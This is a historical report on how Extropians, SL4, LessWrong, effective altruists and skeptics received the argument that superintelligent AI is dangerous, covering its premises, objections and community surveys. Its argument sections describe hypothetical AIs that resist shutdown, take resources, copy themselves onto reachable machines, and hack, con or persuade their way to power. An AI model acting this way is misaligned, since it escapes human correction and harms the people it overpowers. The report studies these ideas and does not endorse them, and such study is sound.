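# How online intellectual communities of the 2010s received the argument that superintelligent AI is dangerous

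## The communities and the argument put to them

A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. By 2010, a small group of writers on mailing lists, blogs and forums had spent about ten years arguing over what one would do. The best known of them, the self-taught American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, made what this report calls the risk argument, that a superintelligence would probably kill or disempower humanity unless its makers deliberately gave it the right goals. The people who encountered the argument early were futurists who already took thinking machines and cryonics seriously, AI programmers, philosophers, economists, and debunkers from the skeptics' movement. Most of them rejected it. Governments took up the subject much later. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley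 Park in England in 2023.

### The mailing lists

Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and fixed intelligence. Their main meeting place in the 1990s was the Extropians list, an email forum run by Max More and Tom Bell's Extropy Institute in California. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counts about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, on Mars, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology, morality, AI and politics. Members included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks. The list's politics leaned libertarian. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, admired the members as "extremely intelligent people throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock",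 and passed on a complaint that they talked too little about what to do now.

The list continued after its institute closed. Vita-More (2006), in *ANNOUNCE*, told members that the board had voted to close the institute because its mission was "essentially completed". She posted the news on extropy-chat, or ExI-chat, which by one veteran's account was the old list on a new platform, with many of the same regulars.

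Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce wanted something more respectable. In *Announcement* (1998), Bostrom invited people on the Extropians list to join a World Transhumanist Association, which would turn transhumanism into "a mainstream academic discipline". Its first mailing list opened the same month, and Bostrom reserved it for people willing to take on tasks (*WTA mailing list*, 1998). By the mid-2000s the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, according to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought*.

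The association's left wing gained its own think tank in 2004, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). In *A New Focus for the IEET* (2016), its director, the sociologist James Hughes, recalled gathering transhumanists who agreed that governments should exist, be democratic and provide public goods. He and his colleagues kept the word "transhumanism" out of the name so that other intellectuals could take part without the stigma. The IEET's website therefore reached bioethicists and progressives who would never have joined the Extropians. Although Bostrom co-founded the institute, Hughes listed its critique of "apocalyptic and anti-political AI risk work" among its achievements.

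Yudkowsky drew a different part of the Extropians' readership to his own list, SL4, which opened in February 2000. The name stands for Shock Level Four, his label for the ideas furthest beyond what most people can calmly discuss. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, and he moderated it accordingly. A member who later wrote *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* remembered that an important topic was whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can learn and do roughly the range of intellectual work a person can. Yudkowsky, who had begun as an optimist, argued that it would be dangerous. The member came to agree, but some of the others never did.

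In July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit built around Yudkowsky's work, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when smarter-than-human minds end the era of human control. The institute's stated aim was to create a Friendly AI, the name used from about 2000 to the mid-2010s for an AI designed to keep goals that are good for people. Later researchers use "alignment" for the underlying problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. From 2006 the institute also held a yearly Singularity Summit, which drew people from well outside its own mailing lists. About 600 came in 2007, when Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, heard them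 wonder whether a superintelligence, rather than keeping humans as pets, would turn the Earth into "computronium", matter rearranged for computing.

People who were trying to build such machines also had a mailing list. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew Yudkowsky from the transhumanist lists, started it in 2004 as the AGI list, with a sister list for discussing the Singularity. The term "AGI" was then only about two years old. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel credits it to his former employee Shane Legg, who suggested it for a book with the working title "Real AI".

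### The blogs and the skeptics

In November 2006 Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of reasoning. Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* transcribes an early snapshot of the site, which lists 21 contributors. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson, Hal Finney and Anders Sandberg came from the Extropians. The others included philosophers such as Michael Huemer and Guy Kahane and economists such as Justin Wolfers, so the risk argument now had academic readers who had never subscribed to a transhumanist list.

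Yudkowsky posted there almost daily, and in February 2009 his posts became the starting material for a separate community blog, LessWrong. It recruited some users from SL4 and at its peak drew over 15,000 page views a day, according to *History of Less Wrong*. Of the communities covered here, only LessWrong's readers filled in a detailed census. Of the 1,090 respondents in *2011 Survey Results*, 89% were men and the mean age was 27. A third were computer scientists, but only 43 people worked in AI and 39 in philosophy. About 28% had been reading since the Overcoming Bias days. The survey was voluntary and included lurkers (only 519 respondents had demonstrably ever posted), so it describes the audience better than it describes the writers. The forums of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with money and careers, took up the argument after LessWrong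 did.

Philosophers also met the argument on their own blogs. One of these, written by the evolutionary biologist turned philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, had direct ties to organised skepticism, the movement of magazines, blogs, podcasts and forums that exposed pseudoscience and paranormal claims. In the interview *Massimo Pigliucci on philosophy clubs and the Community of Reason*, he traced modern skepticism to the late 1970s and the magazine *Skeptical Inquirer*. He said skeptics overlapped heavily with atheists and secular humanists, with the same people going to all the meetings and hearing the same speakers. He thought most members would call theirs a scientific movement, and some of its leading figures were openly hostile to philosophy. This made them an awkward audience for the risk argument, because in 2010 it rested on reasoning about a machine nobody had built and had no experimental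 support.

From 2010, Pigliucci and Julia Galef hosted *Rationally Speaking*, a podcast sponsored by the New York City Skeptics, according to its *About the podcast* page. Skeptics also argued on the forum of the magician James Randi's foundation and on RationalWiki, a debunking encyclopedia whose page on LessWrong dates from May 2010.

The skeptics and LessWrong had more in common than their later quarrels suggest. Nearly three quarters of the LessWrong respondents were atheists with no spiritual leanings, and among those who named the blog that had referred them, the largest group came from Common Sense Atheism. The Singularity Institute put Randi on the programme of its 2010 summit, and the notice on LessWrong, *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010), described him as a "famed Traditional Rationalist". One reader asked whether Randi believed in the Singularity.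 Another doubted that he did, and added that many summit attendees did not think the Singularity was imminent either.

### The argument in five steps

Defenders of the risk argument phrased it in many ways and at very different lengths, but by about 2010 most versions made essentially the following argument.

1. Human-level AI is possible. The brain is a physical system that already does what an AGI would have to do, so another physical system could do it as well. If programmers never learned to write such a mind from scratch, they might copy one by scanning a brain in fine detail, reconstructing its network of neurons and running the model on a powerful computer. Transhumanists called this uploading. The step needs no date: the median guess for the Singularity in LessWrong's 2011 census was 2080.

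2. Human-level AI leads to much smarter AI. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic reasoning. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and its successors would be better still. The result is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that each round of improvement makes the next one larger or faster. A hard takeoff is an intelligence explosion so fast, in days to months, that people have no time to correct mistakes. Hardware gave a second reason to expect speed. One LessWrong commenter in 2010 asked readers to suppose that a human-like mind could have run in real time on a 486, a desktop chip of the early 1990s, if only someone had known the right program. Whoever found the program in 2010 could then run the mind about a thousand times faster than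 a person thinks.

3. Intelligence does not fix goals. This is the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom's paperclip example, from a paper of 2003, makes the point. Imagine a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It understands perfectly well that people find this absurd and would rather live, but that knowledge gives it no reason to stop, because nothing in its goal refers to what people want. It goes on to turn the Earth, and then whatever else it can reach, into paperclips and paperclip factories.

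4. Most goals make resources and survival useful. The paperclip maker does not hate anybody. It needs matter and energy, and people are made of the one and use the other. It will also resist being switched off, since a machine that is off makes no paperclips. The same holds if the goal is to prove theorems or cure a disease. Instrumental convergence is the general claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources and survival. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that drives of this kind would emerge in any sufficiently advanced AI.

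5. Human values are hard to specify. An obvious reply to the paperclip example is to choose a better goal, and fiction had tested that reply long before. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots whose prime directive is to make people happy take over large parts of the world in order to carry it out. People want many things at once, cannot list them all, and disagree about the list. A powerful machine that pursues most of what they want and ignores the rest may sacrifice the rest completely.

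Together, the steps lead to a machine that nobody can outwit, with a goal that is probably somewhat wrong and reasons to take what people need to live. The conclusion requires all five steps. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, should give the conclusion about a one-in-three chance (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). So a person could find every step plausible and still think the disaster unlikely, while a defender could answer that a one-in-three chance of extinction is reason enough to drop other work. Even LessWrong members disagreed about the danger. In the site's 2011 census, 16.5% of respondents chose unfriendly AI as the threat to humanity they feared most, slightly fewer than the 17.8% who chose an engineered pandemic.

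### Chronology

- 1965: Good writes "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", the origin of the phrase "intelligence explosion".
- 1993: Vinge predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, that is, by 2023.
- 2000: Yudkowsky, Atkins and Stoeckel found the Singularity Institute.
- 2008: Omohundro publishes "The Basic AI Drives".
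- 2010: The philosopher David Chalmers examines the intelligence explosion in an academic journal.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes the book *Superintelligence*, and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking draw wide attention to the danger.
- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and AI becomes a subject of everyday public argument.

### Which step each objection denies

Critics rarely rejected every step of the argument. Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong writer, had catalogued and answered many of their objections, and the main ones apply to different steps.

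| Objection | Step denied | Who pressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines cannot think as people do, or will not for a very long time | 1 | Philosophers and skeptics |
| Self-improvement will be gradual and spread over many firms and inventions | 2 | Economists, above all Hanson, and some philosophers |
| Convergence to goodness: a mind becomes more moral as it becomes more intelligent, whatever goals it began with | 3 | Transhumanists |
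| Tool AI: people can build an AI that answers questions or computes plans for a person and takes no actions of its own | 4 | Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell |
| Builders can teach an AI human values while it is still growing up | 5 | AI builders |
| The argument resembles failed prophecies of doom or salvation | None | Skeptics |

The dispute over step 2 matters because the speed of improvement determines how much harm an error at step 5 can do. If AI improves over decades, people can notice a badly chosen goal and fix it, but in a hard takeoff they get only one attempt. One LessWrong reader, commenting on the 2010 summit notice, wrote that only a small fraction of believers in the Singularity expected a takeoff within hours, and named Yudkowsky as one who did. Another reader expected the world after AI to be much like the present one, but more efficient.

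Unlike the other objections, the comparison with failed prophecies relies on the outside view, which means judging a claim by how similar claims have fared, without examining its details. A skeptic who reasons this way can decline to discuss orthogonality or takeoff speeds. Defenders who wanted to reply had to argue about whether the AI argument was more like predictions of the end of the world, which were mostly religious and have all been wrong so far, or early warnings about new technologies, some of which came true.

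## Why LessWrong and the effective altruist forums accepted the argument

LessWrong readers gave little weight to the comparison with failed prophecies. They thought a claim should be judged on its details, and Yudkowsky had spent more than two years writing essays on how to examine them. Effective altruists came to the argument by comparing causes, and a cause with everyone's life at stake ranks high even if the danger is fairly unlikely. Acceptance in both communities was less complete than outsiders tended to assume.

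### Large stakes and modest premises

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, was one of the argument's most important early converts. In May 2011 he defended it by phone and email against Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, and the two edited their exchange into *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits". Karnofsky thought it was too soon to design safety tools, and compared it to designing Facebook before the internet existed. Tallinn answered that he felt like someone with a terminal disease, who does not ask whether this is the ideal year to look for a cure.

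This reasoning rests on an expected-value calculation, which multiplies how bad an outcome is by how likely it is. About seven billion people were alive in 2011, so a 10% chance of extinction meant 700 million expected deaths, not counting people who might have been born later. Research that cut the chance from 10% to 9.99% would save 700,000 lives in expectation. However high the risk, a donor also needs to know how much a small nonprofit could reduce it, and nobody had much evidence about that.

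Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic ten years later, was also on the call and pressed this point. Tallinn had compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one quite unlike what they imagined, in which case their attempts to defuse it might set it off. He suspected that the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would not apply to whatever happened. Tallinn answered that human intelligence had transformed the planet in 100,000 years and wiped out many species as a side effect, so the burden of proof was on anyone who called safety work useless. That history is a decent reason to fear a smarter species, but it is much weaker evidence that work done in 2011 would help.

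Some critics thought the calculation was a trick that used an enormous harm to make a tiny chance seem important. Yudkowsky himself had described this problem in a thought experiment he called "Pascal's mugging," in which a stranger threatens an astronomical harm unless you hand over your wallet. The harm is so large that even a minuscule chance of it seems to justify paying. Defenders of the risk argument mostly denied that they were relying on minuscule chances. A person can refuse the mugger and still insure a house against a one-in-ten risk of fire, because that risk is much larger.

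Members of these forums thought there was a substantial chance that superintelligent AI would be dangerous because each premise of the argument seemed to assume so little. Yudkowsky used the word "antiprediction" for a claim that sounds like a bold forecast but only denies a more specific one. Someone who expects AI to pass the human level, for example, is only denying that progress will halt at the one level of ability that evolution happened to reach. On this view, the skeptics were making the bold predictions. This reasoning works well for the possibility of superintelligence and for the orthogonality thesis, but badly for a hard takeoff, which is itself a specific claim about speed.

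### Essays that taught the premises first

Yudkowsky wrote several hundred posts on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong that readers came to call the Sequences, and long stretches of them are not about AI. They start with ordinary errors of judgement. An early post describes an experiment in which people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Yudkowsky concluded that feelings do not scale with numbers, so anyone comparing large harms has to multiply. In another post he argued that absurdity is poor evidence against a forecast, because many things that later happened would once have sounded absurd.

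Other essays supplied the later steps of the argument without saying so. The posts on evolution describe a process that designs eyes and wings without a mind or any concern for the animals that have them. "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007) describes a machine that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user asks for her to be far from it as soon as possible. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. When Yudkowsky argued in "Value Is Fragile" (January 2009) that a future missing just one human value could be worthless, regular readers had already accepted most of his premises.

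Yudkowsky's long series on quantum mechanics perhaps had the most to do with method. It defended the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Yudkowsky argued that this interpretation was clearly correct, although no experiment at the time distinguished it from its main rivals. Readers who were persuaded had practised accepting a sweeping conclusion on reasoning alone.

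Teaching the premises first has some merit, since nobody can judge a conclusion without understanding its premises. But a reader who has agreed with forty essays in a row may never go back and work out how likely it is that all their claims are true, and the readers who stopped agreeing have usually left.

The census offers some indirect evidence that the essays persuaded readers. A commenter on *2011 Survey Results* combined three measures of attachment to the site (karma, time in the community and how much of the Sequences a person had read) for 822 respondents. More attached members were more likely to pick unfriendly AI as the top threat, expected the Singularity sooner and thought the many-worlds interpretation more probable. They also gave cryonics a lower chance of working, yet were more likely to have signed up for it or to be considering it. Another commenter listed possible reasons,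 including higher incomes and a greater willingness to bet on an unlikely outcome after calculating that it was worthwhile. These results are consistent with members having absorbed the essays, but they fit equally well if people who already thought like Yudkowsky stayed longest. A one-off survey cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Fourteen objections and their answers

Newcomers kept raising the same objections, and members had replies ready. The objections in Sotala's 2007 catalogue, *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*, fall into six groups. In a September 2022 notice at the top of the page, Sotala called the catalogue "pretty outdated" and said he kept it online mostly for its historical value.

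| Group | Objections | Sotala's answer in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Nothing grows forever; graphs prove nothing about the future; intelligence is not a single scale; no machine will be "human-equivalent" | The argument needs a mind smarter than people, not infinite growth. Brain scanning or simulated evolution could produce one, and "human-level" can be a rough term |
| Wrong about motives | A hostile AI is a human projection; a superintelligence would have no reason to care about people; it would delete any goals they gave it | Indifference is dangerous enough. An AI that did care about people would have no motive to delete the caring |
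| Too early | Nobody can usefully work on Friendly AI yet | A culture of caution takes decades to grow |
| Gradual | Methods of control will appear as AI develops | AI could outrun people soon after reaching their level |
| Harmless in practice | An AI would lack humanity's resources; people could use it purely as an adviser; they would never put it in power | It could hack, con or persuade its way to resources, and competition rewards whoever removes the human |
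| Too vague | "Friendliness" has no clear definition; an AI might misinterpret its goals | True, and a reason to fund research |

Sotala gave several replies to the "too early" objection. Researchers had said very little about danger even in the decades when they thought human-level AI was near, so they would not start worrying on their own at the right moment. Caution spreads through a profession slowly, or else after a catastrophe. He cited Chernobyl, where neither the engineers nor the operators had been cautious, and climate change, where activists had talked for decades before anyone took them seriously. Investors who had heard only about the benefits would push for speed and replace any researcher who objected. Finally, early technical choices are hard to undo. He quoted Yudkowsky's warning that neural networks are opaque, and that the field might end up with powerful, mature techniques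 that could not be made safe without starting again.

The last part has held up well, because companies built their strongest AI systems from neural networks that they can only partly interpret. But the same passage assumed that a Friendly AI would be a program that repeatedly rewrites itself while exactly preserving its goal. Companies instead built powerful AI by training networks on huge amounts of data. Starting early on caution was therefore worthwhile, much more so than starting early on that particular design, and Amodei's doubt about the framework looks fair.

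Sotala's answer to "gradual" was that software can improve in ways people cannot. Its owners can add hardware. It can copy itself, with everything it has learned, onto any machine it can reach. It can also study its own program and rewrite it. To show how quickly this might go, he borrowed an example from an early essay of Yudkowsky's in which AIs take over the design of computers and each generation runs twice as fast as the one before. The first generation needs two years to design the second, the second needs one year to design the third, and so on:

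2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

If each generation of AI designs its successor twice as fast as the one before, and the first takes two years, infinitely many generations fit into four years. This is the weakest of the main answers. The sum is correct, but it assumes that every generation takes the same amount of thought to design. If each is twice as hard to design as the last, the extra speed only cancels the extra difficulty, so every generation takes two years and there is no intelligence explosion. Sotala's real-world example does not settle which assumption is better. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, won a war-game tournament with a fleet it had designed in simulated battles, then won again after the organisers changed the rules at short notice. But Lenat had helped it revise its rules of thumb, so a person and a program were improving together, which is roughly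 what the gradualists expected.

Sotala argued that people would not keep an AI as only an adviser, though he did not claim that such a machine was impossible. If two rival companies have equally good AIs, and one requires its managers to approve each move while the other lets its AI act, the second will react faster and the first will be strongly tempted to copy it. He added that some people would prefer an AI that acts independently for everybody's good, because one that obeys whoever owns it can do vast harm in the wrong hands. As computing gets cheaper, smaller groups can make either choice.

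Sotala's argument was very good as a forecast. AI companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks with nobody approving each step, and customers want them largely for the reason he gave. It was less good as an argument for catastrophe, because an AI that can run a company's purchasing without supervision is still far from being able to overpower its owners. Tallinn gave Karnofsky a stronger version. He said that a machine that only answers questions might do damage while working out the answer, for instance by converting everything within reach into computing hardware, and that anyone could attach a trivial program to carry out its advice. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps gives directions without driving the car. He made this dispute central to a critique in 2012 and later reversed his overall view.

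Sotala largely conceded the "too vague" objection. The most promising definition of Friendliness he could offer was Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then steer gently towards that. He admitted that researchers did not yet know what to implement, let alone how. This gave believers a reason to donate, though a sceptical donor could just as reasonably wonder what the money would buy.

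### A reader asks for the evidence

In August 2010 Alexander Kruel, a German member of LessWrong, asked the sceptical donor's question in a post titled *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (SIAI was the Singularity Institute). He wrote that he could follow much of the reasoning but could not tell whether it had any foundation. The estimates supported one another, but he noted that good fiction is internally consistent too. In German he would have called it a castle in the air. He had the same concern about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Even if it was the best interpretation, most people would not build further inferences on it without additional evidence, and the case about superhuman AI seemed to him to be built that way.

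Kruel also asked why Yudkowsky was so alone. Vinge, Hanson, Kurzweil, Minsky and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler knew a great deal about these subjects, yet none of them was giving everything to the institute. No outsider had reviewed the work, but people were donating a lot of money. The post drew more than 500 comments.

One donor, who had personally supplied more than 3% of the institute's operating costs that year, wanted what it was offering, including rescue from death and pain. The donor knew of no other group trying to solve the whole problem, and described supporting the institute as "what's left after a long process of elimination". The donor also thought it "very likely" that the institute would fail in every way, and put more money into savings than into the institute.

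Kruel asked how the donor knew that unfriendly AI was more likely than friendly AI. To him, the claim sounded like saying that a Klingon warbird would probably beat the USS Enterprise, a probability that means something only inside the story. The donor answered that randomly chosen matter is far more likely to form useless clumps than a laptop, so an AI built without special care would probably be unfriendly. This answer is incomplete because programmers do not choose AIs at random, and the dispute was about how far their intentions narrow the range of likely AIs.

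Yudkowsky replied while preparing for that month's Singularity Summit, and asked other members to find the links for him. He argued that Kruel should not suspend judgement because he was uncertain, but should turn his doubts into a probability, discount the benefits accordingly and donate to whichever cause came out best. He said scientists would not review the work because they would gain no prestige from reading such long arguments. He described a hard takeoff, or "FOOM" in the site's slang, as the conclusion of many "disjunctive" lines of reasoning, any one of which would be enough, rather than an assumption. He also thought Kruel had not read enough to judge, and suggested he begin with Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson.

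The point about disjunctive reasoning is a strong one. If there are three independent routes to a takeoff and each has a 40% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. But this raises the probability of only one step in the argument, and the other steps still have to hold. The rest of the reply would have been little help to someone in Kruel's position. He had asked what the probabilities were based on, and Yudkowsky gave him a rule for using probabilities and a reading list. Kruel kept writing critiques, and two years later he added a link to an index of them.

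### How many members agreed

The average LessWrong member was less worried about AI than Kruel had assumed. He had taken the average member to be very worried, in contrast to outside experts. In the site's 2011 census, unfriendly AI ranked second with 16.5%, behind engineered pandemics with 17.8%. In the 2012 census, which had 1,195 responses, unfriendly AI fell to third with 13.5%, behind environmental collapse, and engineered pandemics rose to 23%. At least three quarters of those who answered the 2012 question about donations had given nothing that year to the Singularity Institute or its offshoot, the Center for Applied Rationality.

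Respondents had to pick the disaster most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100, not the one that worried them most. In 2011, a quarter of those who gave a date for the Singularity put it at 2150 or later. Someone with that view could regard AI as the gravest danger humanity would ever face and still choose a pandemic. The figures therefore understate how many members accepted the argument, though they do show that LessWrong was not united in expecting an AI catastrophe within the century.

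The organisers of the 2022 census reported no answer to that question, so it can't be tracked to the present. Other answers had changed considerably. In *2022 Survey Results*, the median date for the Singularity, excluding absurd answers, was 2043, compared with 2080 in 2011. The share of respondents working in AI had risen from 4% to 18%. Only 186 people took part in 2022, but the 2023 survey of 558 people produced similar figures, with a median date of 2040 and nearly 16% working in AI. *2022 Survey Results* also lists a mean of 59.2% under the heading "Global Catastrophic Risk", but doesn't give the wording of the question. The equivalent figure in 2011, 67.6%, was the chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe, so the 2022 figure may also be the chance of avoiding a catastrophe rather than the risk of one.

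### What moved the effective altruists

Effective altruism got its name in 2011, and its early members were mainly concerned with global poverty. The risk argument became much easier for them to take up between 2012 and 2017, partly because Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, published *Superintelligence* with a university press in 2014. The book presented the full case and answered objections to it, whereas previously anyone who wanted the full case had to read hundreds of blog posts in the right order.

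The book did not settle whether AI researchers took the danger seriously. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who had run the LessWrong censuses, was told around 2007 that only internet cranks believed in it. After Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk spoke up, the standard dismissal changed to the claim that no real AI researcher believed in it. Alexander replied in May 2015 with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, which listed only prominent professors and industry scientists in AI who had made several strong statements about a near-term singularity, extreme risk from superintelligence, or both.

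Ten living researchers qualified, along with Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The ten included Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, who wrote that machines with the wrong values could cause "species-ending problems", and Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind, who expected AI to pass human level in the mid-2020s.

The list refuted the claim that no serious researcher was worried. It is a much less reliable count of people who accepted the risk argument, because belief in a near-term singularity was enough to qualify. Hans Moravec welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs. Marcus Hutter believed that thinking would speed up enormously, but that an intelligence explosion would not necessarily follow. Richard Sutton warned against making "superintelligent slaves" and considered it inevitable that ordinary humans would matter less.

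More surprisingly, Alexander also claimed that the two camps hardly disagreed. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and perhaps the best-known sceptic, had said that even a very unlikely and distant danger deserved thought and precautions. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom journalists also presented as a sceptic, thought a small chance of such scenarios was worth time and effort. Believers wanted a few bright people to start working on the problem, not a ban on AI research. But this agreement did not cover the premise that made the matter urgent, that a hard takeoff might leave no time to solve the problem once it arrived. Alexander conceded that this was a serious remaining disagreement, and he saw little sign that most researchers had understood the possibility.

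Funding for AI safety grew at about the same time. Tallinn had already been funding the Singularity Institute. In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tallinn had co-founded, for research on keeping AI beneficial. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Karnofsky helped to lead, made risks from advanced AI one of its priorities. For people trying to choose a career that would do the most good, AI safety now offered salaries, colleagues and respectability.

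Many effective altruists changed their main cause after joining the movement, though no survey shows how much each of these developments contributed. In a 2019 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 42% of respondents said they had switched. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards protecting the long-term future or preventing catastrophes. Roughly 23% of all respondents had therefore moved towards long-term or catastrophic risk causes, although AI was only one of the causes in that category.

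Annual survey ratings also shifted toward AI. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* describes global health and poverty as dominating the early surveys. In 2019, poverty still received the most "top priority" answers, followed by climate change and then AI. In the 2022 survey, which had about 3,000 responses, global poverty and AI risk were the two highest-rated causes, with biosecurity close behind (Jamie E and Moss 2024, *EA Survey*). In the 2024 survey, which had about 1,850 responses, 35% called AI a top priority and 30% called global health and poverty one.

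As on LessWrong, the most committed members were the most convinced. Moss and Schmiess found that people more involved in the movement were more supportive of longtermist causes, which are aimed at the far future. In 2024, concern about AI was also higher among people who were more engaged and among those more willing to back unlikely projects with very large payoffs. Respondents who gave AI a high priority were more inclined to reject the idea that effective altruists should defer to mainstream experts. This reluctance to defer seems at odds with the importance of Alexander's list. Famous names may have made the argument respectable enough to examine, while the people who then embraced it were mostly those prepared to trust their own reasoning.

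People could accept the argument without agreeing on how likely disaster was. By 2023, estimates from people who took it seriously ranged from 2% (the computer scientist Scott Aaronson) to above 90% (Yudkowsky). In a February 2026 survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, 59 respondents gave a median chance of 25% that humanity would die out or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. Most of them thought humanity would probably avoid both outcomes, but like Tallinn in 2011, they considered the risk too high.

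## Transhumanists who expected intelligence to bring goodness

Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to persuade LessWrong that AI was dangerous, but as a teenager on the Extropians list he expected a superintelligence to be moral by default. Other transhumanists continued to expect this long after he had stopped. Their view, convergence to goodness, was that a mind becomes more moral as it becomes smarter. If this is true, the paperclip maker could never become very intelligent without realizing that making paperclips does not justify destroying a planet. The sensible policy would then be to build the smartest possible machine as soon as possible, as the young Yudkowsky planned to do.

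The obvious objection is that many clever people are wicked. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall responded to it in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*. He thought humans were "just barely smart enough to be called intelligent" and just barely good enough to be called moral. He attributed much of their nastiness to traits inherited from animal ancestors, such as sexual jealousy and obedience to whoever ranks highest, and thought a designed mind could do without them. But believers disagreed about how intelligence would produce goodness, so an objection to one account often does not apply to another.

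### Why a smarter mind might be a kinder one

One account starts from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Suppose "torturing people for fun is wrong" is true in roughly the way that "91 is not a prime number" is true. Many people get 91 wrong at first glance and correct themselves when they think harder. A superintelligence would think much harder about ethics as well as arithmetic, so it should make fewer moral mistakes than any human. On this account, anyone who really sees that an act is wrong already has a motive not to do it.

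Yudkowsky at first expected intelligence to bring goodness. In January 1999, in an Extropians thread called "Subjective Morality", he said nobody knew what the objective morality was, including him: "If I did, I wouldn't be building SIs [superintelligences] to clue me in". The next day he suggested defining objective morality as "the set of choices made by an SI". He expected superintelligences either to choose alike or at least to agree that some choices were wrong. Under this definition a superintelligence cannot act immorally, but only because the meaning of "moral" has changed, and people still have no assurance that they would survive its choices.

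Hall's account relied on self-interest and did not require moral facts. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both cheat. When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperation can become the better strategy. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of such repeated games, and a simple program that cooperated first and then copied its opponent's last move did best. Hall thought AIs would be better placed than people to benefit from cooperation. They could keep track of far more partners and open their own programs to inspection to prove that they would keep a promise. They could also expect to live indefinitely, which would make any crime more likely to be discovered eventually. He also cited World Bank figures in which natural resources made up only 2% of the wealth of rich countries,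 while about 80% was intangible, mainly education and working institutions. Looting such a society would therefore destroy most of what made it rich.

Hall also used the economic law of comparative advantage to argue that even very productive AIs would gain by trading with people. Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys. You trade him 12 widgets for all his doohickeys, which leaves you with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys. Making those alone would have taken you eight and a half hours. Joe ends the day with 12 widgets, when he could have made only eight himself.

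The example compares trading with Joe to leaving him alone, but omits the option of taking his workshop. An AI can copy itself, and a copy at Joe's bench could make the eight doohickeys in two hours and 48 widgets in the other six. The AI would finish the day with 112 widgets and eight doohickeys, more than twice as many widgets as it got by trading. Cooperation is worthwhile when the other side can retaliate or has something that nobody can take by force. Hall saw part of the problem. He warned that large differences in ability among AIs could remove the pressure to return favours, and that corporate and military AIs would probably start out selfish or aggressive. He relied on a slow takeoff, with about a decade between the first general self-improving AIs and much more capable ones, to keep any single machine from getting far ahead.

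Mark Waser, an AI researcher and frequent poster on the AGI list, proposed a design based on cooperation. In *Rational Universal Benevolence* (2011), he complained that Friendly AI staked humanity's future on a single untested approach and divided the universe into "us" and "them". He wanted to base machine ethics on game theory and on what biologists know about the evolution of morality, and he expected intelligent beings with their own goals to see the advantage of belonging to a community that respected everyone's goals. His design has the merit of not depending on working out humanity's ideal wishes, but a machine that no longer needs the community has less reason to stay in it.

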